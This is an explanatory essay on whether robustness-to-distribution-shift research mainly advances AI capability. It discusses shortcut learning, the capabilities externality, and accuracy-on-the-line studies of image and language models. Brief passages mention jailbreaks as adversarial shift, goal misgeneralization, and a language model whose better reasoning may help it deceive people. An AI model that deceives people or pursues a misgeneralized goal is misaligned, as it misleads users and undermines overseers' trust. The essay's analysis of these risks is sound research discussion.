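# Does research on robustness to distribution shift mainly make AI systems more capable?

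## Distribution shift and the research meant to withstand it

A machine-learning model learns from examples. To build a pneumonia detector, developers collect chest X-rays labelled with diagnoses and run a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The X-rays come from particular hospitals, scanners and years. Statisticians describe this source as a probability distribution, called the training distribution, which gives the frequency of each combination of input and correct answer. Distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. After a shift, models often perform worse and sometimes behave in ways nobody intended. Researchers who work on robustness try to prevent both problems.

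Developers usually test a model on examples held back at random from the same collection as its training data. A model can score well on this in-distribution test and still score badly on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different source.

### A pneumonia detector at a second hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared how well models performed on X-rays from the institution where they were trained and from elsewhere. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions (the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana). They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network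 trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on images from NIH. A network trained at NIH scored 0.750 on NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but these included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the researchers could have missed a real drop.

A network trained on pooled images from the two large hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images but only 0.815 in Indiana. The high combined score came largely from identifying which hospital an image was from, not from detecting pneumonia better, since within each hospital the network did about as well as the single-hospital networks had (0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at NIH). At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A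 separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites, in part from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

To test whether this cue caused the worse performance, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on familiar hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The exact size of the Indiana drop is uncertain, given the 39 cases, but a drop is what one would expect if the network had relied on signs of the hospital rather than signs of the disease.

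### Kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the input (the pixels of the X-ray) and $y$ for the correct output (pneumonia or not). The distribution of the two together splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each answer is given the input. Either factor can change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$, but the relation between input and answer, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, a camera that has started to blur, and a car built for American roads and imported to Britain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the textbook remedy and its weaknesses.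 The remedy is to retrain with each training example weighted by $P_{\text{test}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. If the two distributions are far apart, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. Worse, checking that $P(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same requires correct answers from the new setting, which are usually missing.

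In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, gives the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 is likely to name Paris Saint-Germain, but the answer has since become Inter Miami. Better use of the old data can't fix this, because the new answer isn't in it. The X-ray study probably contained some concept shift too, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a scan as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other institutions used. The different rates of pneumonia are closer to what statisticians call label shift, in which $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$, the appearance of each class, does not.

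A change in the mix of subgroups is subtler, since every kind of case was present in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write both distributions as mixtures of the same groups with different weights:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on a group that makes up 95% of the training data, and 40% of the time on the remaining 5%. Its average accuracy is about 95%, which looks fine. If the small group grows to half of the cases, accuracy falls to 69% though the model has not changed at all. Since the future weights $\beta_g$ are unknown, a common aim is to do as well as possible on the worst group:

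$$\min_f \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\ell$ measures its error on one example. Guarding against the worst group is the same as guarding against the worst mixture, because a mixture's error is a weighted average of its groups' errors and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

Finally, an adversary may choose the inputs. The standard formal version lets the attacker add a small change $\delta$ to each input, and trains the model against the most damaging change available:

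$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(y, f(x+\delta))\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the worst change of size at most $\epsilon$, and the outer step adjusts the model to get the altered input right. Real attackers are not bound by this size limit. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that malware need not look almost identical to a harmless program, so long as it gets past the detector. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) also counts jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a language model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse, as a shift of this type.

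No method can cope with every shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that a model can generalize to new data only if some relation connects the environments seen in training to the one in which it will run. Each robustness technique therefore relies on an assumption about what will stay fixed, and it can fail when that assumption is wrong.

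### Ordinary training, spurious features and scaling

The usual baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), a formal name for ordinary training. Given $n$ examples pooled from all sources, it picks the model with the lowest average error:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

This formula does not distinguish a cue that defines the answer from one that merely accompanied it in the training data. The hospital's metal token is a spurious feature, meaning an accompanying cue that predicts the right answer in training but not after the shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows well on grass but fail when the cow stands on a beach.

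"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions varied, because it had learned position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training set favored shape over position or pixel count, but the network's design did affect which of these it could learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used position in this way.

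The other way to improve a model is scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computation. Researchers have long disagreed about how far scaling solves the problem of distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues argued that spurious features do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude, because large collections have systematic biases too. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a year later that data and parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) largely shaped the performance of many systems, but that even petabytes of driving data had not made self-driving cars reliable in rare road situations. These judgements are now old by the field's standards, but they bear on how much robustness research adds, since work on a specific failure adds less if scaling would remove that failure anyway.

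### The strands of robustness research

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is the broad name for attempts to keep a model accurate on data from a new source. Domain generalization is a more specific version, in which a model trains on several sources and must then work on one it has never seen. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from practice. One of them contains tissue slides from five hospitals and is used to test tumour detectors on a hospital absent from training.

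Other researchers study inputs corrupted by things like blur or noise, or rare inputs such as a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, which a self-driving car should disregard. Work on adversarial robustness deals with inputs designed to cause an error.

OOD detection has the more modest aim of flagging inputs that are unlike the training data, so that the system can hand over to a person or fall back on a safe action. It need not improve the prediction itself. A monitor that stops a car in unfamiliar fog makes the car safer but no better at driving in fog, a difference that matters when judging which strands of robustness research raise capability.

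Success in one strand does not guarantee success in another. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand image corruptions but not a move to a different dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images.

### Why safety researchers and companies wanted it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed robustness to distributional change among five research problems concerning accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. It proposed that a model in a new setting should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. The second goal came from a failure that some of the paper's authors had seen in speech recognisers. Models trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones, and were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. Similar confidence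 in a medical classifier could keep a wrong diagnosis from reaching a human reviewer. An automated safety check that relies on a trained model has the same problem, because it can fail silently in the unfamiliar conditions it was installed to handle.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) has a chapter called "Robustness", which covers extreme or unusual events and adversaries. OOD detection falls under a separate heading, "Monitoring". The robustness chapter cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The chapter also proposes research on the problem of agents that competently do the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that books a flight to the wrong city without difficulty. Researchers now call the general problem goal misgeneralization.

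The choice of topics was partly strategic. In comments published by the Alignment Newsletter, Dan Hendrycks said that he and his coauthors wrote for machine-learning researchers in general, did not discuss artificial general intelligence, and wanted problems that would matter for both near-term and long-term safety. He hoped that more than a third of the field would work on safety. A programme meant to attract that many people was likely to include problems whose solutions have ordinary uses.

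Plaut makes a more general case for the safety motive. If a system had behaved badly in training, its developers would presumably not have released it, so bad behaviour after release probably reflects some difference between training and deployment. He grants exceptions, including faults that testers missed or accepted and harms that arise only when several well-behaved agents interact. The argument shows that much of AI safety involves distribution shift, but not that the usual robustness methods address the dangerous part.

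Companies also had reasons to want robustness, since a product has to work for customers whose data the developer never saw. Two of the WILDS datasets are based on commercial uses, one on judging the sentiment of product reviews by new users and the other on suggesting the next piece of code in an unfamiliar codebase. A hospital that buys an X-ray system wants it to work on its own scanners. Even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted that a speech system that was no longer overconfident would have obvious practical value.

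Hendrycks and colleagues argued that developers have commercial reasons to make systems partly robust, but little reason to prepare for extreme events outside past experience. This is plausible, since frequent errors hurt a firm's sales and it may never encounter a once-in-a-century one, but they did not measure where the incentive ends. Where the incentive does apply, the same improvement serves both safety and sales, and safety work can have a capabilities externality, a gain in general capability as a by-product. The open question is whether research on robustness to distribution shift mainly produces models that perform better everywhere, and so advances general capability more than safety, or whether enough of it addresses failures that larger models and more data would not fix.

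## What it means for robustness research to drive general capability

People who say that robustness research mainly advances capability can mean different things. They may mean that coping with unfamiliar inputs is part of being capable, that robust models make better products, that developers reuse robustness methods to build stronger models, or that the research brings powerful AI sooner. Each claim needs its own evidence, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

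All four depend on what counts as general capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) connects the term to accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. The paper does not extend it to every possible task because, by the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all of them. A model can only be generally capable across the tasks people care about. The definition leaves open whether an unusual input, such as a road in thick fog, belongs to a typical task.

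### Four readings of the claim

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) supports the idea that robust performance is itself part of capability. It describes generalization as the ability to handle situations unlike those a system has met before, and it ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle. At the low end, a classifier sorts new pictures of cats and dogs after training on many similar ones. In the middle, a system copes with a whole field of activity, including situations its developers could not have foreseen, as a fully self-driving car would. At the top, a system takes on entirely new tasks, as humans do. The paper uses "robustness" for the low end, where new inputs come from a known source, but robustness to distribution shift is often closer to the middle, which would put it nearer to general intelligence than ordinary test accuracy is.

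How much this settles depends on how one measures robustness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. They ran each agent under normal conditions, then again with reworded instructions, failing tools or reformatted data, and took the ratio of the two accuracies:

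$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy under normal conditions}},\; 1\right)$$

If robustness means accuracy after a distribution shift, it is close to being capability by definition. If it means the share of accuracy that survives the shift, a more capable model need not be more robust, so researchers have to measure whether it is. For example, an agent whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36% scores 0.9 on this second measure. A stronger agent that falls from 80% to 72% also scores 0.9, though its accuracy after the shift is twice as high.

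Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Overall reliability rose only a little over that period, while accuracy rose much more. Overall reliability includes consistency across repeated runs and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, as well as robustness, so this gap doesn't show that robustness is separate from capability. Most models already scored near the maximum on robustness to failing tools and reformatted data. The newest models generally did modestly better with reworded instructions, and larger models were generally more robust. Consistency seems more separate from capability, since smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. The tests used fairly mild changes and no adversaries, so they provide little evidence about harder shifts.

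Others mean that robustness research helps companies release products. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they help prevent AI risks on the scale of human extinction. He gave out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10, the joint lowest score, though he called the scores entirely subjective. He also thought the area was unlikely ever to be neglected, because technology companies need robust systems before they can release products. Rabanser and colleagues show why that need is growing. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable when nobody does. Making the agent more dependable could open up a market for it without teaching it any task it couldn't already do sometimes.

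A method invented for robustness may also improve training in general. In a companion post to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and a co-author compare several kinds of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. For images, adversarial training sharply reduced ordinary accuracy at the time. For text, automatically generated attacks did little for general capability, but difficult examples written by people did seem to improve it. The effect on capability can therefore differ between methods within one strand of robustness research, and we would need a history of each method to know which ones developers reused.

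The claim that robustness research brings powerful AI sooner is the hardest to establish, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the research. Critch's point about incentives weakens this claim. If companies would have solved a robustness problem anyway, an academic paper that solves it a few months earlier speeds up progress by a few months at most, and adds equally little safety. Rabanser and colleagues are confident that measuring reliability will accelerate model development, since developers must understand failures to build more capable agents, but they don't estimate by how much. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal, said that as far as its author knew, nobody had systematically evaluated the wider question of how to weigh capabilities against safety. It warned that researchers' attitudes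 might reflect a wish to continue their own work.

Capability research can also improve robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the examples of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting hidden parts of it, and pretraining, in which a model trains on a large general dataset before its specific task. Both make models more accurate and improve several measures of robustness and monitoring. This complicates any argument from a correlation between capability and robustness, because one would expect more capable models to be more robust even if robustness research had contributed nothing.

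### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a diagram of three models to show how safety work can advance capability as a side effect. Compared with Model A, the starting point, Model B does better on a measure of safety but no better on general capability, and Model C does better on both. As an invented example, suppose A, B and C score 50, 60 and 60 for safety, and 70, 70 and 80 for capability. A paper that reported only the safety scores would make B and C look equally good. C's extra 10 points of capability are the capabilities externality.

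Model C might still be safer than A overall, but this is harder to judge because greater capability prevents some mistakes and makes others more dangerous. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a language model whose improved reasoning helps it avoid harmful answers but may also help it deceive people. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, so that safety rises more than it would have by default. They suggest that more cautious researchers try to avoid raising capability at all.

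"By default" can be made more exact. Let $S$ be the safety score, $K$ the capability score, and $f(K)$ the safety score that ordinary models with capability $K$ tend to reach. Then the gain from A to C splits into two parts:

$$S_C - S_A = \underbrace{f(K_C) - f(K_A)}_{\text{expected from capability}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{the rest}}$$

If ordinary models gain 9 safety points for every 10 points of capability, then 9 of C's 10 safety points would be expected from its capability gain, and $D$ is 1. B's capability did not change, so its $D$ is 10. "Mainly" can then be measured as the share of safety gains from robustness research that would be expected from capability gains alone. $D$ doesn't measure how much harm each point prevents, and a small $D$ could include preventing the failures that matter most.

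The split is only as reliable as the measures used to make it. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest checking a method's effect on measures such as Atari game scores or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard test for image classifiers. These measures show changes in the model itself, but not whether the method makes a product easier to sell or whether another team later adapts it to train a stronger model. A method can therefore look like model B and still advance capability in the commercial or indirect sense.

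Safety metrics can also partly measure capability, even when nobody intends them to. Rabanser and colleagues summarize how predictable an agent is with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). They subtract this from 1 so that higher is better. An agent that reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The score rises even though the agent's confidence still doesn't distinguish the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail. For this reason, Hendrycks and his co-author advise safety researchers to use metrics that separate calibration (whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time) from accuracy.

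### Anomaly detection as a worked example

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the idea to anomaly detection, another name for OOD detection. They score detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same quantity as the AUC in the pneumonia study. Here each pair has one unfamiliar and one familiar input, and the detector orders the pair correctly if it gives the unfamiliar input the higher unfamiliarity score.

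Suppose a detector gives three unfamiliar images scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two familiar ones 0.5 and 0.2. It scores the unfamiliar image higher in five of the six unfamiliar-familiar pairs, failing only on 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUROC is about 83%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image models' anomaly detection performance (AUROC) against their ImageNet accuracy and found that more accurate ordinary models also tended to detect anomalies better. A researcher could therefore report progress on anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. But the plot also shows that a method can improve detection with little gain in accuracy.

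The trend line reaches an AUROC of only about 88% when extended to 100% ImageNet accuracy. A classifier that never mislabelled a familiar photograph would still rank about one in eight pairs of familiar and anomalous images in the wrong order. This figure is extrapolated from 2022 models, and the line might not stay straight or look the same with a different set of anomalies, so it should not be taken as a limit on current systems. It does suggest that work on anomaly detection could add something that higher accuracy alone did not provide. Hendrycks and his co-author also mention that mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images and their labels, is a common way to improve general performance but makes anomaly detection worse.

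Most work on anomaly detection looks for a better way to compute an anomaly score from an existing model. It leaves the model unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy cannot change. Some other methods do alter what the model learns, but Hendrycks and Mazeika judged that these were not very useful for general capability either. Anomaly detection is therefore one of the clearer exceptions to the claim that robustness research mainly advances capability, but only if it counts as robustness research. Hendrycks and Mazeika classify it under monitoring.

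### Fog, corrupted images and an unfamiliarity alarm

Suppose a self-driving car that used to fail in fog can now cope with it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* would rank this as a step towards the broad competence expected of a fully self-driving car. It is a weak example of *general* capability, because driving in fog does not make a system better at chemistry or translation. It is a much stronger example of commercial progress, since the manufacturer can now sell the car in foggier places. Whether the work helps anyone build stronger models depends on how the engineers did it. If they collected a million hours of foggy driving, most of the benefit is limited to cars, but a new training method that makes vision models ignore weather might also work in other systems.

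Greater robustness doesn't automatically improve safety either. Hendrycks and Mazeika break risk down into the hazard, exposure to it and vulnerability to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. But exposure may rise if owners of a car that handles fog better drive in fog more often. If crashes per foggy kilometre fall by half and foggy kilometres triple, the car is more useful but crashes in fog rise by 50%.

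Suppose an image classifier's accuracy stays at 76% on clean pictures and rises from 40% to 50% on blurred ones. It looks like model B, and by the usual test there is no capabilities externality. But if a tenth of the pictures that customers take are blurred, their average accuracy rises from 72.4% to 73.4%, and to them this is a better classifier. Some of the apparent separation between robustness and capability therefore comes from leaving blurred pictures out of the test of ordinary accuracy. The change is also slightly useful commercially. Whether it helps build other models depends on the method and cannot be determined from the two accuracy figures.

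A detector that only flags unfamiliar inputs adds almost nothing to capability on the first reading, which counts robust performance as part of capability. It can still be very valuable to a company. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a firm could let an agent act alone on the half of its tasks where it is most confident and send the rest to human reviewers. This requires only that the agent's confidence rank the tasks roughly by how likely it is to get them right. A firm could use a reliable detector in a similar way. Developers might also use the detector to choose which new inputs to label and train on, which would help them build a stronger model.

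In all three cases the system becomes more useful, so if "drives capability" means "makes products better", the claim is true of a great deal of robustness research. In that sense it is also true of seat belts and brakes, so it doesn't show that the research does more for capability than for safety. None of the cases shows that powerful AI will arrive sooner. For that, the extra sales would have to pay for development that would not otherwise have happened, or the method would have to spread. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a related worry, that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier. They reply that many companies still had no credible safety efforts, but accept that the field should watch for this problem.

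### The argument in premises

The more demanding version of the claim concerns what the research does to models. It can be set out as follows:

1. Performance under distribution shift is largely general capability.
2. Robustness research, and not only scaling, produces much of this performance.
3. Little of what the research yields is separate from general capability.
4. So robustness research mainly advances general capability.

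Measured correlations between robustness benchmarks and general capability bear directly on Premise 1, which is about models. They can't establish Premise 2, which is about causes, because pretraining and scale may have raised both scores. Premise 3 says that $D$ is usually small. Someone could accept Premise 1 and still reject Premise 3, because capability might account for most of performance under shift across all models while robustness research contributes specifically to the rest, as with the anomaly detectors that score above the trend.

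The premises are also in tension, because evidence for one can weaken another. If scaling alone makes models robust, that is strong evidence for premise 1, since robustness then arrives along with everything else that larger models do better. But it weakens premise 2, because robustness research would have added little to what scaling provides. The research might then be wasted effort, but it would not be driving capability. If the research instead produces large gains in robustness that scaling does not, premise 2 becomes much more plausible. But if ordinary accuracy stays the same, those gains are separate from general capability, which weakens premise 3.

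Robustness research drives general capability only if it has produced improvements that scaling alone would not have supplied and that also raised performance on ordinary tasks. A training method might do this by helping a model learn more from the same data, so that it does better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and developers might then adopt it for every model they build. For capability to be the field's main effect, such methods must make up most of what it has achieved.

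The claim also requires a fair way to assign credit. If robustness research includes any work that made models more robust, then pretraining on large and varied data counts, and premise 2 is easy to defend. But Hendrycks and Mazeika list pretraining as capability research that happened to help safety, and by that standard the robustness papers that measured the benefit of pretraining did not create it. Restricting the field to methods designed for distribution shift makes the claim more interesting but much harder to prove.

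## How accuracy on new data follows accuracy on familiar data

If performance under distribution shift is largely general capability (premise 1), models that do better on familiar data should also do better after a shift. The simplest test is to score many models on a familiar test set and a shifted one, and see whether the same models score higher on both. Researchers first did this on a large scale between 2019 and 2021 with image classifiers, and much of the direct evidence still comes from those models.

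### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019, developers had tuned image classifiers against the same ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade, so high scores might have reflected those particular pictures more than an ability to recognise objects. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set the same way as the original. They took photographs from Flickr, an image-hosting site also used for the original, that were uploaded in a similar period. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the pictures in grids of 48 that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each category, the researchers drew ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test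 set, for a total of 10,000.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking barely changed. The first-placed model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, while a model called ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line summarised the results well:

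$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{original}} - 20.2\%$$

Each ten-point gain on the old test therefore came with a gain of about eleven points on the new one. If developers had mainly been fitting their models to the old pictures, the later, most heavily tuned models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the slope was even steeper, at 1.69.

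Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were a little harder. When they took only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, the average drop shrank to 3.2 points, and with the most frequently selected pictures accuracy rose by 2.1 points. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that much of the original drop came from a statistical bias in the matching. When only a few workers judge each picture, some pictures get a high selection frequency by luck, so a set that looks matched can contain harder pictures than intended. After correction for this bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The size of the drop is therefore poor evidence of how fragile the models were. The stable ranking of the models is more reliable, because a straight line fitted the results well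 on all three versions of the new test set.

### Accuracy on the line

A recreated test set is one of the mildest shifts. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for larger shifts in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). For each pair of familiar and shifted datasets, they trained many models on the familiar data, measured each model's accuracy on both datasets, and plotted one dot per model. They used more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours (which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures) to modern neural networks. The shifts included artificial fog, altered lighting, satellite photographs from later years, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places.

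The dots fell closest to a straight line after the researchers rescaled both axes:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the line's slope and intercept, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Plain percentages can't follow one straight line everywhere because they stop at those limits. Recht and colleagues' formula, for instance, would predict a negative accuracy on the new test for a model that scored 18% on the original.

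Miller and colleagues measured the line's fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for 219 models on the recreated ImageNet test, 0.997 for 1,060 models on a recreated CIFAR-10 test, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite photographs. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line ($R^2$ of 0.881), and models trained from scratch followed another much more loosely (0.536).

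In several of the tests, the researchers also varied one thing at a time and found that training for longer, using more data from the same source, or changing the model's size moved models along the line. The fit is tight partly because the plots include both very weak and very strong models, so a high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that two good models with nearly equal scores will keep their order on new data.

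There are at least two simple accounts of why a line might appear. Recht and colleagues imagined that each picture has a difficulty $\tau$ and each model a skill $s$, and that the model is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's rescaled accuracy is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

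A second test set has a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but its rescaled accuracy is also a linear function of $s$, so the two rescaled accuracies lie on a line when plotted against each other. In this model a single number, skill, determines how well a system does both before and after the shift. This is a simple version of premise 1. Recht and colleagues stressed that they did not regard the model as the true explanation.

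Miller and colleagues instead described the shift itself. Suppose there are two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, and the shift moves the centres apart or together and also nudges them in a random direction $\Delta$. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary whose direction is $\theta$, the result is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

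where $\alpha$ rescales the distance between the centres, $\gamma$ rescales the spread of the clouds, $\sigma$ is the original spread and $\beta$ is the size of the random nudge. The first term is a line. The second is how far an individual model departs from it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular $\theta$, so the second term nearly vanishes for every model.

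This account also suggests when to expect exceptions. If an adversary picks $\Delta$ after studying the models, or if a model's pretraining data contained information about $\Delta$, then $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are related and models can fall far from the line.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated robustness from ordinary accuracy much as $D$ in the previous section separated safety gains from what capability alone would predict. They fitted a baseline $b$ to ordinary models, so that $b(x)$ is the usual shifted accuracy of a model with familiar accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference:

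$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - b(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))$$

In this invented example, the baseline is $b(x) = 1.1x - 20$, in percentage points. A team starts with a model that scores 70% on familiar data and 57% on shifted data, and it tries three changes.

| Invented model | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 57% | 57% | 0 |
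| Larger model | 80% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Model with method M | 70% | 62% | 57% | +5 |
| Model with method N | 60% | 50% | 46% | +4 |

The larger model moved along the line. It gained 11 points on shifted data and is the best of the four there, but its effective robustness is zero because any ordinary model with 80% on familiar data would do as well. Method M moved its model above the line by raising shifted accuracy 5 points without changing familiar accuracy. Method N also moved its model above the line, but only because familiar accuracy fell more than shifted accuracy, which left the model worse on both.

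To detect cases like N, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method (for N, $50 - 57 = -7$). When they tested models on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset but a negative average relative robustness.

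Effective robustness depends on which models define the baseline, and it is harder to interpret for a model trained on different data from theirs. For example, Miller and colleagues found that models trained only on ImageNet formed a separate line on the two CIFAR-10 tests. Their accuracy on the two tests was closer to equal, presumably in part because neither test matched their training data. Two versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, were also slightly above the ordinary line.

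### Tests on language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for a similar relation in language models. They compared losses instead of accuracies. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), they found that loss on one dataset, $L_y$, generally follows loss on another, $L_x$, along a curve:

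$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each dataset, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve. The researchers then retrained models with one thing changed. Switching from the transformer, the design most language models use, to Mamba, a quite different one, barely changed the curve. Changing the model's size also had little effect, but changing the pretraining text shifted the curve a lot. Two models trained on the same text that reach the same training loss should therefore do about equally well on the test tasks, even if they differ in design or size.

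This is good evidence that the image results were not peculiar to images, but two limitations weaken it. First, a model can have a predictable loss and still give useless answers. The curve described one Mamba model's loss well, but that model never beat guessing on a set of science questions. Second, the models that the researchers trained themselves for the main comparison had only about 420 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

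*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that models' loss on familiar text predicted their loss on computer code better than several geometric properties of their internal representations did. Some researchers now take the relation between performance on familiar and new data for granted. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares fine-tuned language models on several shifted datasets, but first statistically removes the effect of accuracy on familiar data, which would otherwise dominate the comparison.

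Zhang et al. (2024) did a language-model counterpart to the ImageNet replication in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They tested models on new problems written to resemble those in GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some models had probably memorised part of the old set, but many, especially the strongest, showed little sign of it.

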